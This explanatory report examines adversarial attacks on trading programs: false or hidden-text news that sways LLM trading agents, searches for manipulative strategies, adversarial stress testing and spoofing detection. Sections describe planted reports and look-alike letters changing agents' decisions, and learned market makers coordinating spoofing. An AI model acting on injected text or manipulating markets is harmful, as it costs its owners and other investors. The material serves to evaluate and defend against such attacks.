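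An attack that changes a trading agent's decision may not lose it money, because the original decision may have been no better. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models in 91 runs and found that their choices did no better than random shares from the same industry. The agents bought the shares with the most positive news, but they earned as much when they saw no headlines. Giving such an agent false news replaces one useless signal with another. In the Bitcoin test, three rival methods of writing false news raised the attacked agent's return from 23.5% to between 40% and 53%.

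The largest average loss in the table is also less impressive than it looks. Yan and colleagues report one return for each condition, and Wang found that two runs of the same model with different random seeds differed by 5.2 points on average. Yan and colleagues' agent earned 11.6% with real news, 5.3% with false news and 7.8% with no news, so false news lowered its return by only 2.5 points compared with no news. A second agent earned 5.8% with false news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but its normal return in their other tests was about 1%.

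Rizvani and colleagues found surprisingly large losses from a small intervention. Reading the news raised their program's return from 7.9% to 19.2%, a gain of 11.3 points. The test covers about 4,200 combinations of company and day, yet disrupting just one removed about a third of that gain on average. One day's headlines about one company can hardly account for so much of the gain. The undisturbed run may have been lucky, so that most changes to its sequence of trades would have lowered its return. Testing harmless random changes to the headlines would show how much of the loss came from deception.

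The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study could publish text and change the agent's standing instructions to encourage errors such as overconfidence. It changed about 16 of 60 daily decisions when it could do both, and about 14 when it could only publish text. In the text-only case, the agent's return rose to 39%.

### Would a better model help?

Better models resist some false information, but not reliably. Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest attacks against newer or larger models. The attacks changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. In another of their tests, false reports placed among ordinary headlines changed 46–72% of the decisions of four models from three companies. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had ignored the same reports when they were labelled as adversarial. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so these rates may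 not apply to the best current agents.

Changing a decision after a false report can be reasonable. If a credible report says that the police have arrested a company's chief executive, a person might sensibly sell too. The tests of visible false news had no human traders for comparison, so they do not show that language models are more gullible than people. Hidden text is different, because a person would see only the genuine headline. Rizvani and colleagues found large differences between models. Look-alike letters changed the trading program's return by 0.5 points on average with OpenAI's o3, and by 4.5 points with FinBERT, a smaller model for financial text. A filter that replaced the look-alike letters stopped that version of the attack completely.

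For visible false news, how the agents were arranged mattered more than the model. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, false reports changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. When three analyst agents reported to a fourth that combined their views for the trader, the figure fell to 9%. When the analysts debated instead, it was 74%, because repeated discussion made the false report look like a consensus.

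### Two false headlines that moved the market

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the companies in the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Prices recovered soon after the denials.

The speed suggests that algorithms sold shares, but not that they had read the post. Some programs sell because prices are falling, and market makers' programs may withdraw their orders when prices move sharply. People could also have read the short post and traded within three minutes. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part.

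On 7 April 2025, a false headline saying that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs spread on X. CNBC showed it on screen, and Reuters repeated it from CNBC. US share prices jumped, then fell back within minutes when the White House denied the report. People at news organisations helped spread the error, and the price movement alone cannot show how much of the buying came from programs that read headlines. A false headline is also not necessarily a deliberate attack.

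Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, and share prices soared. No reader, human or machine, could have known from the wording of the first headline that it was false on Monday, since much the same news was true on Wednesday. Wang and Saxena argue more generally that a filter that examines only the text cannot reliably separate an invented report from genuine breaking news. A trader can wait for a second source, but in this case Reuters was not an independent check on CNBC.

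### Agents with real money

A "live" test may use current prices without real money. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, agents competed in the US stock market from November 2025 with $10,000 each in simulated capital.

Other agents have traded real money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe 3,505 accounts that their company's users funded with the cryptocurrency ether. A language-model agent ran each account for three weeks in February and March 2026. The agents traded 12 highly speculative tokens, with a total volume of about $20 million. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. Most agents on the company's later platform traded with simulated money.

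Ordinary brokers have also begun letting customers connect outside agents of this kind to their accounts. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood began a trial in 2026 and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. In a survey by Rizvani and colleagues, 19 of 27 finance practitioners said it was at least somewhat common to use AI for news-driven trading or for judging the mood of news. The sample is small, and common use does not mean that a model can trade without human approval.

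The agents on the cryptocurrency platform often acted alike. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. They used the same model and watched the same 12 tokens, so a rush like this can happen without deception. Because many real accounts can make the same trade at about the same time, a successful false report would be more valuable to an attacker.

It is much harder to establish whether false text has misled agents trading real money. The main findings of Barton and colleagues concern settings, position sizes, exits and profits, so they do not answer the question. To find out, an agent's owner would need to know what it had read before each trade. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), even research on manipulated inputs does not record the inputs behind each decision and where they came from. Without such a record, an owner who saw a bad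 trade might not be able to connect it to a false post.

### What publishing does not solve

Publishing false text nearly closes the gap between designing an adversarial input and producing it. The text is itself the input, so the attacker doesn't have to find orders that would create it. The attacker still has to get the text into the victim's news feed and make it credible.

The success of a false report can depend heavily on whether it names a source. When Wang and Saxena removed the source from one report, its success rate against their agent fell from 100% to zero, although they tested this on only one share. Other systems may be less sensitive to sources. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) found that planted articles could shift a language model's forecasts without imitating a reputable outlet.

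To profit, an attacker would have to take a position before publishing a false report, and the report would then have to move the price. The people behind a false report about the company Farmland Partners bet beforehand that its share price would fall, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). In Wang and Saxena's replay, each false good-news report led the victim to commit about $16,000, or 80% of its buying power. An order of that size would barely move a large company's share price, so the attacker would need to mislead many victims at once or target a thinly traded share.

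Such a bet can lose money, and it leaves a trading record that investigators can compare with the time of the post. The text also contains a claim that the company or a journalist can check, often within minutes, whereas an order contains no explicit claim. An anonymous account hides the attacker better but gives readers less reason to believe the report. A hijacked news account is more convincing, but the attacker has to break into it, and its owner will probably deny the report quickly.

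## What would be needed to find an adversarial agent that works?

False text can mislead only programs that read it. To attack a program that uses the order book, an attacker still has to search possible trading rules for an adversarial agent, one that reliably makes the victim trade badly. The search is difficult because every trial costs money and its result depends partly on luck.

### What the search requires

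Larsen and Veiby, the Norwegian day traders, had almost everything they needed. They knew whose program they were trading with, could see it respond to each trade, and needed little capital or speed. But they had no safe place to experiment, because their test trades were also the alleged offence.

An attacker in a busy, anonymous market has much less information to learn from. A surrogate model trained on public data helps little if the victim is unusual. The attacker also can't easily tell whether an attack worked, because most of its profit or loss comes from price moves it did not cause.

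To measure its own effect on the price, a trader needs to know what the price would have been without its orders. Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, trained a neural network on artificial markets to estimate this. In ABIDES, they checked its estimates by rerunning the same simulated market without the added orders. The average effect was 0.38 standard deviations of the earlier price movements according to the network, and 0.28 according to the reruns. They also applied the network to about 6,100 bursts of trading in cryptocurrency contracts and Nasdaq shares. Those estimates looked like market impact, but they can't be confirmed in the same way because a real market can't be rerun.

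The attacker needs enough capital to cover the losses from failed trials as well as to honour its orders. It also has to finish the search before the victim's model changes, so a year-long search is useless against a firm that retrains its model every month.

Trying many rules also makes the best result misleading, because it is partly due to luck. Researchers often judge a result by its t-value, the average gain divided by the typical random error in that average, and treat values above about 2 as unlikely to be luck. But if an attacker tests 100 worthless rules, the best will typically have a t-value of about 2.5. So the attacker has to retest the best rule on new trials, which takes more time and money.

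### A search in an artificial market

Tsaknaki and colleagues studied a much simpler search. Their artificial market has no victim and no order book, and a single trader tries to profit from its own effect on the price. At each of 21 steps, the trader buys or sells a quantity v, which is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The market price S then changes as follows:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + θ · sign(vₜ) · |vₜ|^δ + σ · ξₜ

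The middle term is permanent market impact. The last term is a random price move, in which ξ is a fresh draw from a bell curve and σ sets the volatility. The trader deals at Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ rather than exactly at the market price, so the price per unit rises with the size of a purchase and falls with the size of a sale. The researchers set θ to 0.0001, κ to 0.0003 and δ to 0.1.

Because δ is below 1, impact is concave, meaning it grows more slowly than trade size. Ten purchases of one unit raise the price by 0.0010 in total, but one sale of ten units lowers it by only 0.00013. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell in a few large trades. Timber Hill's program was an extreme case of the same weakness, with a δ of zero.

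The definition of manipulation comes from Huberman and Stanzl (2004). A round trip is a sequence of trades that add up to zero, so the trader ends with no holdings. The market allows manipulation if some round trip has a positive expected gain. In this model, the expected gain is:

E = −[Σ f(vₜ) · (vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T) + κ · Σ vₜ²]

Here f(vₜ) is the permanent impact of one trade, and the bracket after it is the total quantity the trader has left to trade. If a purchase raises the price and the trader still has more to sell than to buy, the product is negative and adds to the gain. The last term is the trading cost. Doubling every trade multiplies the gain from impact by 2.14 but the trading cost by four, so the manipulation is profitable only up to a certain size. For example, selling ten units at once brings in 0.0030 less per unit than the market price, a loss larger than the gain from the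 purchases.

The researchers first worked out the best strategy that uses one buying speed and one selling speed. With their settings, it buys about 0.18 units at each of the first 18 steps and sells 1.1 units at each of the last three. They also ran a numerical optimiser that could vary the quantity at every step. This search was difficult even with complete knowledge of the market. From 500 random starting points, the optimiser settled on many different strategies, some of which looked alike but had different expected gains.

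Both strategies use the true values of θ, κ and δ, which a real trader wouldn't know. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of trading without knowing them. The first estimates the values from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each traded at a constant speed, and then optimises as if the estimates were correct. The second uses reinforcement learning, with only the time, the price and the trader's own holdings as inputs. It trains on 500 round trips, using one neural network to choose the trades and another to estimate how much future reward they will bring.

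The researchers then tested every strategy on 1,000 new round trips at three levels of volatility. The table gives the average gain in ten-thousandths of a price unit, with t-values in brackets. The two estimation methods have no single t-value because they repeated the whole procedure 100 times for those methods.

| Strategy | High volatility (0.0168) | Intermediate (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
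| Best two-speed strategy, true values known | 32 (0.70) | 14 (1.75) | 13 (2.39) |
| Numerical optimiser, true values known | 48 (0.54) | 25 (1.58) | 23 (2.22) |
| Learner, 500 practice round trips | 11 (0.83) | 5 (2.34) | 5 (3.26) |
| Values estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Values estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |

At intermediate volatility, the learner was the only strategy with a t-value above 2, although it earned less than half as much as the two-speed strategy. Its t-value was higher because its results varied less than a third as much, since it held fewer units while the price moved at random. Under concave impact, small trades move the price more per unit than large ones, so the learner's smaller trades reduced its profit proportionally less than its risk.

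Tsaknaki and colleagues also count two other gains at this volatility as significant, but their figures do not support that. The two-speed strategy has a p-value of 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The method that used 5,000 orders produced a significant result in only 5% of repetitions, about what chance would produce.

The estimates were inaccurate because random price moves are much larger than the effects being measured. With 500 orders at high volatility, the average estimate of δ was 0.99, when the true value was 0.1. The standard error of κ was several times its true value, so some estimates must have made trading look almost free, or even profitable. An optimiser using such estimates will trade up to its limit of 15 units a step, which probably explains the huge losses. The learner avoided them because the rewards it trained on included the real cost of each trade.

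### What the learner had to discover

The learner bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last one. It did not have to discover much of this pattern. The rules forced it to end with no holdings, so they supplied the sale, and the reward formula determined that it would begin by buying:

reward = Sₜ · vₜ − κ · vₜ²

A purchase costs money, so the first term should have a minus sign. As printed, the formula counts the price of a purchase as income. Tsaknaki and colleagues show that with this formula the most rewarding single trade is always a purchase, of size S/(2κ). When they reversed the sign, the learner sold first instead.

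In this market, either direction could be profitable, because selling first and buying back later works just as well as buying first. A market where only one direction was profitable would have been a stricter test of the learner. With the sign as printed, the profit from a whole round trip also counts against the learner. The researchers gave later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones, so the purchases counted for more than the final sale, which may be why the learner kept buying.

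The learner mainly had left to learn how much to buy. It started with large trades in both directions and settled on small purchases. The variation in its gains rose in exact proportion to the random price moves, which suggests that it traded almost the same quantities at all three volatilities. Either the researchers reused one trained learner, or training led to the same answer even when prices were eight times noisier. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can find a sensible trade size with little data, but it is weak evidence that a learner can discover manipulation unaided.

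The artificial market was also unusually easy to manipulate. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) measured the impact of large orders by individual traders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found exponents tightly clustered around 0.5. With that exponent, a sale of ten units moves the price 3.2 times as much as a sale of one, compared with 1.26 times in the artificial market. Real impact also fades, so early purchases would do less to raise the final selling price.

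### How many trials does an attacker need?

No method had a significant gain at high volatility, but the two-speed strategy is still profitable on average. Its expected gain is the same at all three volatility levels because volatility does not appear in the formula. Higher volatility only increases the random variation, and 1,000 round trips were too few to detect the gain.

The number of round trips needed for a given t-value is:

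n = (t × standard deviation / average gain)²

At high volatility, the two-speed strategy gained 0.0032 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1442. Reaching a t-value of 2 would therefore take (2 × 0.1442 / 0.0032)², or about 8,100 round trips. The researchers assume that an order lasts 0.39 trading days, so an attacker who ran the round trips one after another would need more than 12 years.

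Even this is far too optimistic, because the average of 0.0032 was high by chance. Its random error was about 0.0046, larger than the average. The formula for the expected gain gives a true average of only about 0.0010. The next table repeats the calculation with that figure.

| Volatility per step | Standard deviation of the gain | Round trips for a t-value of 2 | Trading years |
|---|---|---|---|
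| 0.0168 | 0.144 | 77,000 | 119 |
| 0.0037 | 0.031 | 3,600 | 5.6 |
| 0.0030 | 0.026 | 2,400 | 3.8 |
| 0.0020 | 0.017 | 1,100 | 1.7 |

The second row corrects a probable mistake in the experiment. Tsaknaki and colleagues based the high volatility on Microsoft shares in April 2018. They calculated 0.0168 as the typical price move over an entire order, but then added a random move of that size at each of the 21 steps. Spread across the 21 steps, the same volatility is about 0.0037 a step, so their intermediate case is more realistic.

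With these numbers, an attacker has only about an even chance of reaching a t-value of 2, since luck can also make the measured gain too small. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many round trips. The calculation covers only testing one finished strategy. The learner's 500 practice round trips would take another nine months, and the 5,000 orders for the estimation method would take almost eight years.

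An attacker could start trading without waiting for proof, but would risk losing money. At the highest volatility, an attacker using the two-speed strategy would still have a 41% chance of a net loss after 1,000 round trips, or about a year and a half.

An attacker could shorten the search by running trials in 100 different stocks at once, although market-wide price moves would affect many of them together. Offsetting some of those moves with trades in an index fund would reduce the random variation, and halving that variation cuts the number of trials needed to a quarter. The search would shorten most if the attacker could measure the victim's reaction directly, as Larsen and Veiby could, instead of inferring it from profit.

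### Who is best placed to search?

An outsider, the firm that owns the victim, and an exchange or regulator would face very different searches.

| | Outsider | Firm that owns the victim | Exchange or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the victim | An imitation built from public data | An exact copy | Its orders, and its software on request |
| Signal of success | Own profit | Every prediction, order and loss | Orders and trades of every account |
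| Cost of a trial | Trading losses and fees | Computing time | Computing time and staff |
| Repeating a trial without the attack | Impossible in a live market | Easy in a simulator | Easy in a simulator |
| Legal position | Live trials may be manipulation | Free to test its own program offline | Can arrange tests with firms' agreement |

The firm's greatest advantage over an outsider is in the number of trials. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, it could run a strategy twice with the same random price moves, once with market impact and once without. The random part would cancel exactly, so the firm could measure from a single pair of runs the gain that an outsider needs thousands of round trips to measure. In a simulator where traders react to each other, the two runs would diverge and the firm would need more pairs, but each would take only computing time.

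The firm also does not need the attack to be profitable. It wants to know what could make its program lose money, so an attack that costs $50,000 is still worth finding if a rival might pay that much to carry it out. The firm can start with a white-box attack, then measure how much of the damage remains when the attacker sees only public data.

Finding an attack on a crude program would be trivial. The invented version of Timber Hill's program, for example, moved its prices by half a krone after every trade. If the attacker can buy 1,000 shares, buy ten, or sell up to 1,000 at each step, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions, including the one that gained 1,965 kroner. A computer could test them all against a copy of the program almost immediately.

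The firm's main disadvantage is that it has to simulate all the other traders, while an outsider who trades live faces their real reactions from the start. The outsider can also choose the easiest victim in the market and needs only one weakness, but the firm has to look for all the weaknesses in its own program.

Exchanges and regulators can look for attacks that no single firm would find. An exchange could test several firms' programs together, which might reveal combinations like the two market makers that learned to coordinate their spoofing in Cartea and colleagues' experiment. It also already has records of millions of real encounters between accounts. It could use them to see which orders came before a program's losses, but it would still have to test whether those orders caused the losses.

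In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail collects order and trade data from across the stock and options markets. Twenty-nine exchanges and associations run it jointly, but in November 2026 the markets regulator, the SEC, proposed taking direct control of it, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data straight to the SEC. Even with full control, the SEC would have the orders but not the models that produced them, so it would need the firms' help to test how a program responds to an attack.

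### Adversarial search as a stress test

Goldblum and colleagues proposed that firms use adversarial attacks to examine a price-prediction model before deployment or after a major market event. Firms usually run a new model on historical data, but that data may not include the conditions under which the model fails. Computing an attack is a way to search for those conditions.

Existing rules require firms to test their trading algorithms but do not explicitly require testing them against an opponent. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which remains part of UK law, requires trading algorithms to behave as intended and to keep working in stressed markets. Firms must test this in an environment separate from their live systems. Each firm's annual stress test must include twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that the firm handled in the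 previous six months.

Those volume tests measure capacity. A program can process twice its normal messages and still respond badly to a few small purchases, as Timber Hill's did. A more relevant rule in the same regulation requires the firm to limit how many times a strategy can repeat, after which the system must switch itself off until a member of staff restarts it. A low enough limit would have interrupted the Norwegians' method, although it would also interrupt some legitimate trading.

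In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined how ten trading firms apply these rules. The firms tested with simulated theoretical scenarios, past periods of market stress, or both. Some firms' tests were too simple or covered too few market conditions. Past periods of stress are useful, but they contain no opponent looking for the program's weaknesses.

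To add an opponent, a firm could place a copy of its production program, including its risk limits, in a simulator whose traders react to orders. It could then train an attacker to maximise the program's losses minus the attacker's own costs. If those costs were left out, the attacker might spend enormous sums pushing the price up or down. The firm should repeat any successful attack in several simulators with different traders, because a weakness that appears in only one may be an artifact of that simulator. After repairing the program, it should train a new attacker, since the old one was trained to exploit only the old weakness.

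*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) uses a related method to train a market maker. An adversary selects unfavourable market conditions for each episode, and the market maker learns to limit its losses in them. This prepares the market maker for bad markets in general, but because the adversary does not have to create those conditions by trading, the market maker may also become cautious about situations that no attacker could produce. The study judges the market maker by its worst outcomes instead of its average performance, which is sensible for adversarial tests too.

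Better simulators would make the tests more informative. *TradeFM* (2026) presents a neural model that generates order flow. The paper suggests using the model as a background market for training other agents. It reports a test that added orders at ten times the normal frequency, and describes the resulting price movements as realistic. A firm would still need to compare the size of those movements with measurements from real markets, because neural simulators can react far too strongly.

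A firm also has to decide when to repeat the test. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. An automated attacker is well suited to this because the firm can rerun it after every update with little extra effort.

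A firm that trains an attacker against its own program may end up with a strategy that also works against its competitors. The FCA found that some firms considered misconduct more thoroughly when monitoring completed trades than when testing new algorithms. Firms that run adversarial tests would need to record who can use the trained attackers and keep them away from live trading systems.

### An experiment that could settle market transfer

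A decisive experiment would take an attack developed in a simulator and use it unchanged against real trading programs in a market that reacts. The researchers would register the finished attack and their measure of success in advance, so they could not keep changing the attack until it worked.

The victims should be copies of programs that firms actually use, including their risk limits and normal delays. The attacker would receive only what an outsider could obtain, such as public market data and confirmations of its own trades. An exchange could host the programs so that neither the researchers nor rival firms saw the code.

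A lawful setting already exists in part. The UK rules in *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues* require trading venues to offer members a test environment separate from the live market. It can be a simulation that reproduces live trading as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or a set of test symbols that stand in for real securities. The exchange would have to persuade many firms to connect their programs at the same time, because an empty test market would be of little use. It could also pay firms according to their results, so their staff have a reason to protect the programs.

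The researchers would assign each combination of share and day at random to one of four groups:

- no attack;
- random orders with the same sizes, timing and cancellations as the adversary's;
- a simple handwritten rule, such as adding orders to one side of the book;
- the adversarial agent.

Comparing the agent with random orders would show whether its choices matter, which Ataiefard and Hemmati's experiment could not establish. Comparing it with the handwritten rule would show whether machine learning adds anything to ordinary spoofing.

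The main measure should be the victim's change in profit relative to the random-order group, because an attack transfers if the victim loses more than it would from random orders. The researchers should also report the attacker's profit or loss after fees and the cost of closing any remaining position, because a profit-seeking attacker would use the attack only if it made money.

Each firm should enter two copies of its program and run them in separate sessions. One would stay unchanged, while staff could retrain, restrict or switch off the other. Comparing the two copies' results would show how quickly firms can protect themselves. The researchers would also have to count the profits that a cautious program misses by trading less.

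Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose the agent reduces the victim's daily profit in a share by one-tenth of that profit's standard deviation. The researchers would need about 1,600 share-days in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups. With four groups and 100 shares, the experiment would take about 63 trading days, or longer if profits in different shares rise and fall together. An effect five times as large would need only about 63 share-days per group.

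A test environment would still lack ordinary investors with their own reasons to trade. A live experiment could include them, and Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) showed how to randomise one in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. In each market, they either raised the predicted probability by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. They registered the plan in advance and had approval from an ethics board.

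Other traders reversed part of each push, mostly in the first week, but some of the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with a matching market on another website, were harder to manipulate. Results were broadly similar in a second experiment, where traders used a currency they could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast these lasting effects with an earlier experiment by Camerer (1998), who placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them after about 12 minutes. The effect of those bets seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes.

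Unlike a stock exchange, Manifold sets its prices with a formula, so the researchers knew exactly what each push would cost. In a pool with 100 yes shares and 100 no shares, for example, raising the probability from 50% to 55% would take about 10.6 units of currency. The experiment also measured prices rather than any particular program's decisions. But because it assigned markets at random, the untouched ones showed what prices would have done anyway, a reliable comparison that studies of historical manipulation lack.

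A similar experiment on a stock exchange would need the regulator's permission and the victims' consent. To avoid spoofing, the researchers would have to test an agent that placed only orders they were willing to have filled. Even then, its trades might fit the legal definition of manipulation, as Larsen and Veiby's did. Investors other than the victims would not have agreed to take part, so the researchers would also need strict limits on order size and a fund to compensate anyone who traded at a distorted price.

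## How hard would adversarial agents be to detect?

An exchange could fairly easily find an agent that keeps placing and cancelling large orders from one account. An agent whose orders resemble ordinary trading would be much harder to find, and a regulator might struggle to show that its trading was illegal. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have built detectors for spoofing and similar manipulation, not for agents trained against a particular trading algorithm.

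### Who can see the attack?

A victim can see that the order book changed but not who changed it. Byrd points out that nobody can use public market data to trace two orders to the same trader. But the victim also has a record of what its own program predicted and did, which outsiders lack. Citadel's analysts used the firm's data to connect its losses with large orders that disappeared, though they didn't learn whose orders they were.

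A broker sees its own customers' orders. Byrd describes a 2020 study by Mendonça and De Genaro, who obtained a Brazilian broker's records in which each trader had an anonymous code. They used a decision tree, a series of simple questions that experts had written, to find likely spoofing.

An exchange can link the orders on its own market to its members' accounts. EU rules also require exchanges there to record a code for the algorithm behind each automated order. A regulator may be able to combine the records of several exchanges, as US regulators do through the Consolidated Audit Trail. Researchers rarely get such data. *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) relied on private records that identified each user.

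The exchange's records are usually enough to detect ordinary spoofing, because the large order, the trade on the other side and the cancellation can all appear under one account. An attack that exploits a quirk in one trading program might leave only small, unremarkable orders in those records. The damage would appear in the victim's records, which the exchange does not have.

### Alerts from fixed rules

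The simplest surveillance systems use fixed rules. A rule might raise an alert when an account places a large order, trades on the opposite side and then cancels the large order within seconds. An investigator can see why the alert went off and ask the trader for an explanation.

*Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (Tuccella, Nadler and Şerban, 2021) describes a rule for detecting spoofing on cryptocurrency exchanges. The rule flags a cancelled order that was large compared with the 25 best price levels, was close to the best price and coincided with a jump in volatility. In March 2020, it flagged four large orders to buy ether on the exchange Kraken. It missed others at the beginning and end of what looked like the same episode, which the researchers marked by hand.

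Lower thresholds would have caught more of those orders but also flagged more legitimate ones. Most orders in US securities and commodities markets never trade, according to Thomson Reuters' *Spoofing* (2019), and many lawful strategies involve cancelling orders. A market maker, for example, replaces its quotes whenever the price moves.

Rules work best against a trader who repeats the same conduct. WatersTechnology's *Market Cops Dust for Fingerprints in Modern Spoofing Cases* reports that in 2011 Alan Jukes, a surveillance analyst at ICE's European futures exchange, built a tool that raised hundreds of alerts a day about one crude oil trader. Any one alert might have had an innocent explanation, but it would be difficult to explain hundreds a day that way.

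A rule that examines one account at a time can miss manipulation in which one account places the misleading orders and another makes the profitable trades, because neither record contains the whole sequence. The same problem arises when the activity is split between exchanges, or between related products such as a share and a contract based on it. Stenfors, Doraghi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Cross-Market Spoofing* that manipulation across related markets is less likely to be caught.

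A regulator that can link accounts to a common owner can examine their orders together. That check would not have exposed the two market makers in Cartea and colleagues' experiment, which had no common owner but learned to coordinate their spoofing. To find such a pair, a regulator would have to compare accounts with no known connection. A market with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible pairs, so even if only one innocent pair in 10,000 looked suspicious by chance, the search would produce about 50 false leads.

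### Training a detector

A machine-learning detector uses a rule fitted to examples instead of a handwritten one. According to Wang and Wellman's *Market Manipulation* (2020), Nasdaq announced in 2019 that it had trained a surveillance system on historical data and known patterns of abuse. Academic researchers have far fewer examples. Wang and Wellman say that there is no substantial set of real order records labelled as manipulation. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) draws the same conclusion from the small number of regulatory cases and treats detection as a problem without labels.

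Some researchers train detectors on prosecuted cases. *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums* (2023) lists studies that used cases from the Chinese and US authorities. Byrd describes another, by Li, Wu and Liu (2017), which used published Chinese enforcement actions to identify the days when manipulation took place. Because these labels cover whole days, a detector can learn that a share traded unusually on a certain day without learning which orders were responsible.

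Other researchers make their own labels. Tuccella and colleagues trained a neural network on the episodes their rule flagged. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Kularatnam and Stathaki, 2024) also uses an algorithm to label recorded order books. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) inserts artificial spoofing into recorded data. Byrd generated both the spoofing and the normal trading in ABIDES.

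The table compares their results. Recall is the share of manipulative examples that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

| Study | Data | Source of the labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuccella and colleagues | Cryptocurrency order books, 2019–20 | A fixed rule, with some corrections by hand | 84% recall, 35% false-alarm rate |
| Kularatnam and Stathaki | Five securities on five US exchanges | A labelling algorithm | 86% accuracy, F1 score of 46% |
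| Lin and Yang | Three Nasdaq shares on one day in 2015 | Artificial spoofing | 95% recall, 40% precision |
| Byrd | A simulated market | The identity of the simulated spoofer | Almost 100% recall, 99.8% precision |

Tuccella and colleagues set their network a harder task than the others did, because it had to warn traders before the manipulation was over. It used ten seconds of data that ended two seconds before the flagged cancellation. Their 35% false-alarm rate is an average over four samples, and the worst sample had a rate of 68%. That sample contained 15 manipulated sequences among 1,488, so the detector would have produced about 14 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones.

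The detector also transferred poorly from one episode to another. After training on the first sample, it scored 86% on new data from that sample but only 58% and 60% on two of the others (guessing scores 50%), even though all four samples were labelled using the same definition of spoofing. It would probably do worse against an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit any existing definition.

Kularatnam and Stathaki used a temporal convolutional network, which searches for patterns across a series of successive order books. They report an accuracy of 91% when every example was spoofing and the network only had to classify it as buy-side or sell-side. With normal trading included, accuracy was 86%, and the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, fell from 80% to 46%. When manipulation is rare, a detector can have high accuracy by labelling almost everything normal.

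Under one proposal, experts would examine what the network flags, and the system would then rank new cases by their similarity to those the experts confirmed. This would save investigators time on familiar kinds of spoofing, but the ranking would tend to place a new kind of attack near the bottom because it would resemble none of the confirmed cases.

Lin and Yang used representation learning, which trains a neural network to compress a stretch of order-book data into a short list of numbers. Training makes the lists for manipulated examples similar to each other and different from the lists for normal ones. They then ran a standard outlier-detection method on these lists. With the best network, this method found 95% of the inserted spoofing, and 40% of its alerts were correct. On the original data, it found 74% of the spoofing, and 16% of its alerts were correct. Complex spoofing was harder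 to find than simple spoofing.

These figures come from recorded markets in which nobody reacted to the inserted orders. The network may have learned to recognise signs of the insertion as well as of spoofing. Lin and Yang chose a day with no reported manipulation, but the data they treated as normal may still have contained unreported manipulation.

Byrd's results are almost perfect because the task was easy. The recogniser used 20 successive actions by one trader to classify whether that trader was the simulated spoofer. It needed only the type of each action (order or cancellation) and its side (buy or sell). On about 520,000 test sequences, it made 36 false alarms and missed the spoofer once. The market had only a few kinds of trader, each following a fixed strategy, so a spoofer stood out much more than it would among thousands of real firms.

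Fabre and Challet avoid using labels by estimating when a misleading order would be profitable. For each large order, they use their price predictor to calculate how much a spoofer could expect to gain by placing it, moving the price and trading on the other side. In data from a few days in December 2024, they found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market.

It is implausible that nearly a third of large orders were spoofs. The method identifies an opportunity, which an honest trader's order can create as easily as a spoofer's. It could still help an exchange choose which orders to examine first, especially if the exchange can check whether the same account traded on the other side. But it would miss a trader who loses money in the market to profit from a contract elsewhere.

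### Learning from those who were caught

Detectors trained on prosecuted cases learn from manipulators who were noticed, identified and considered worth prosecuting. Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law* counted 15 US criminal cases against 20 people for spoofing in futures and similar markets since 2011, and 61 civil actions by the CFTC. These cases are enough to describe common tactics but far too few to represent everything traders might try.

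The record also reflects what the authorities pursue. *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums* cites a study of Taiwan in which almost 97% of the manipulation cases prosecuted from 1991 to 2010 involved trading, and only 3% involved false information. Manipulation through trading may have been that much more common, or it may have been easier to prove. Either way, a detector trained on those cases would have had few examples of false information to learn from.

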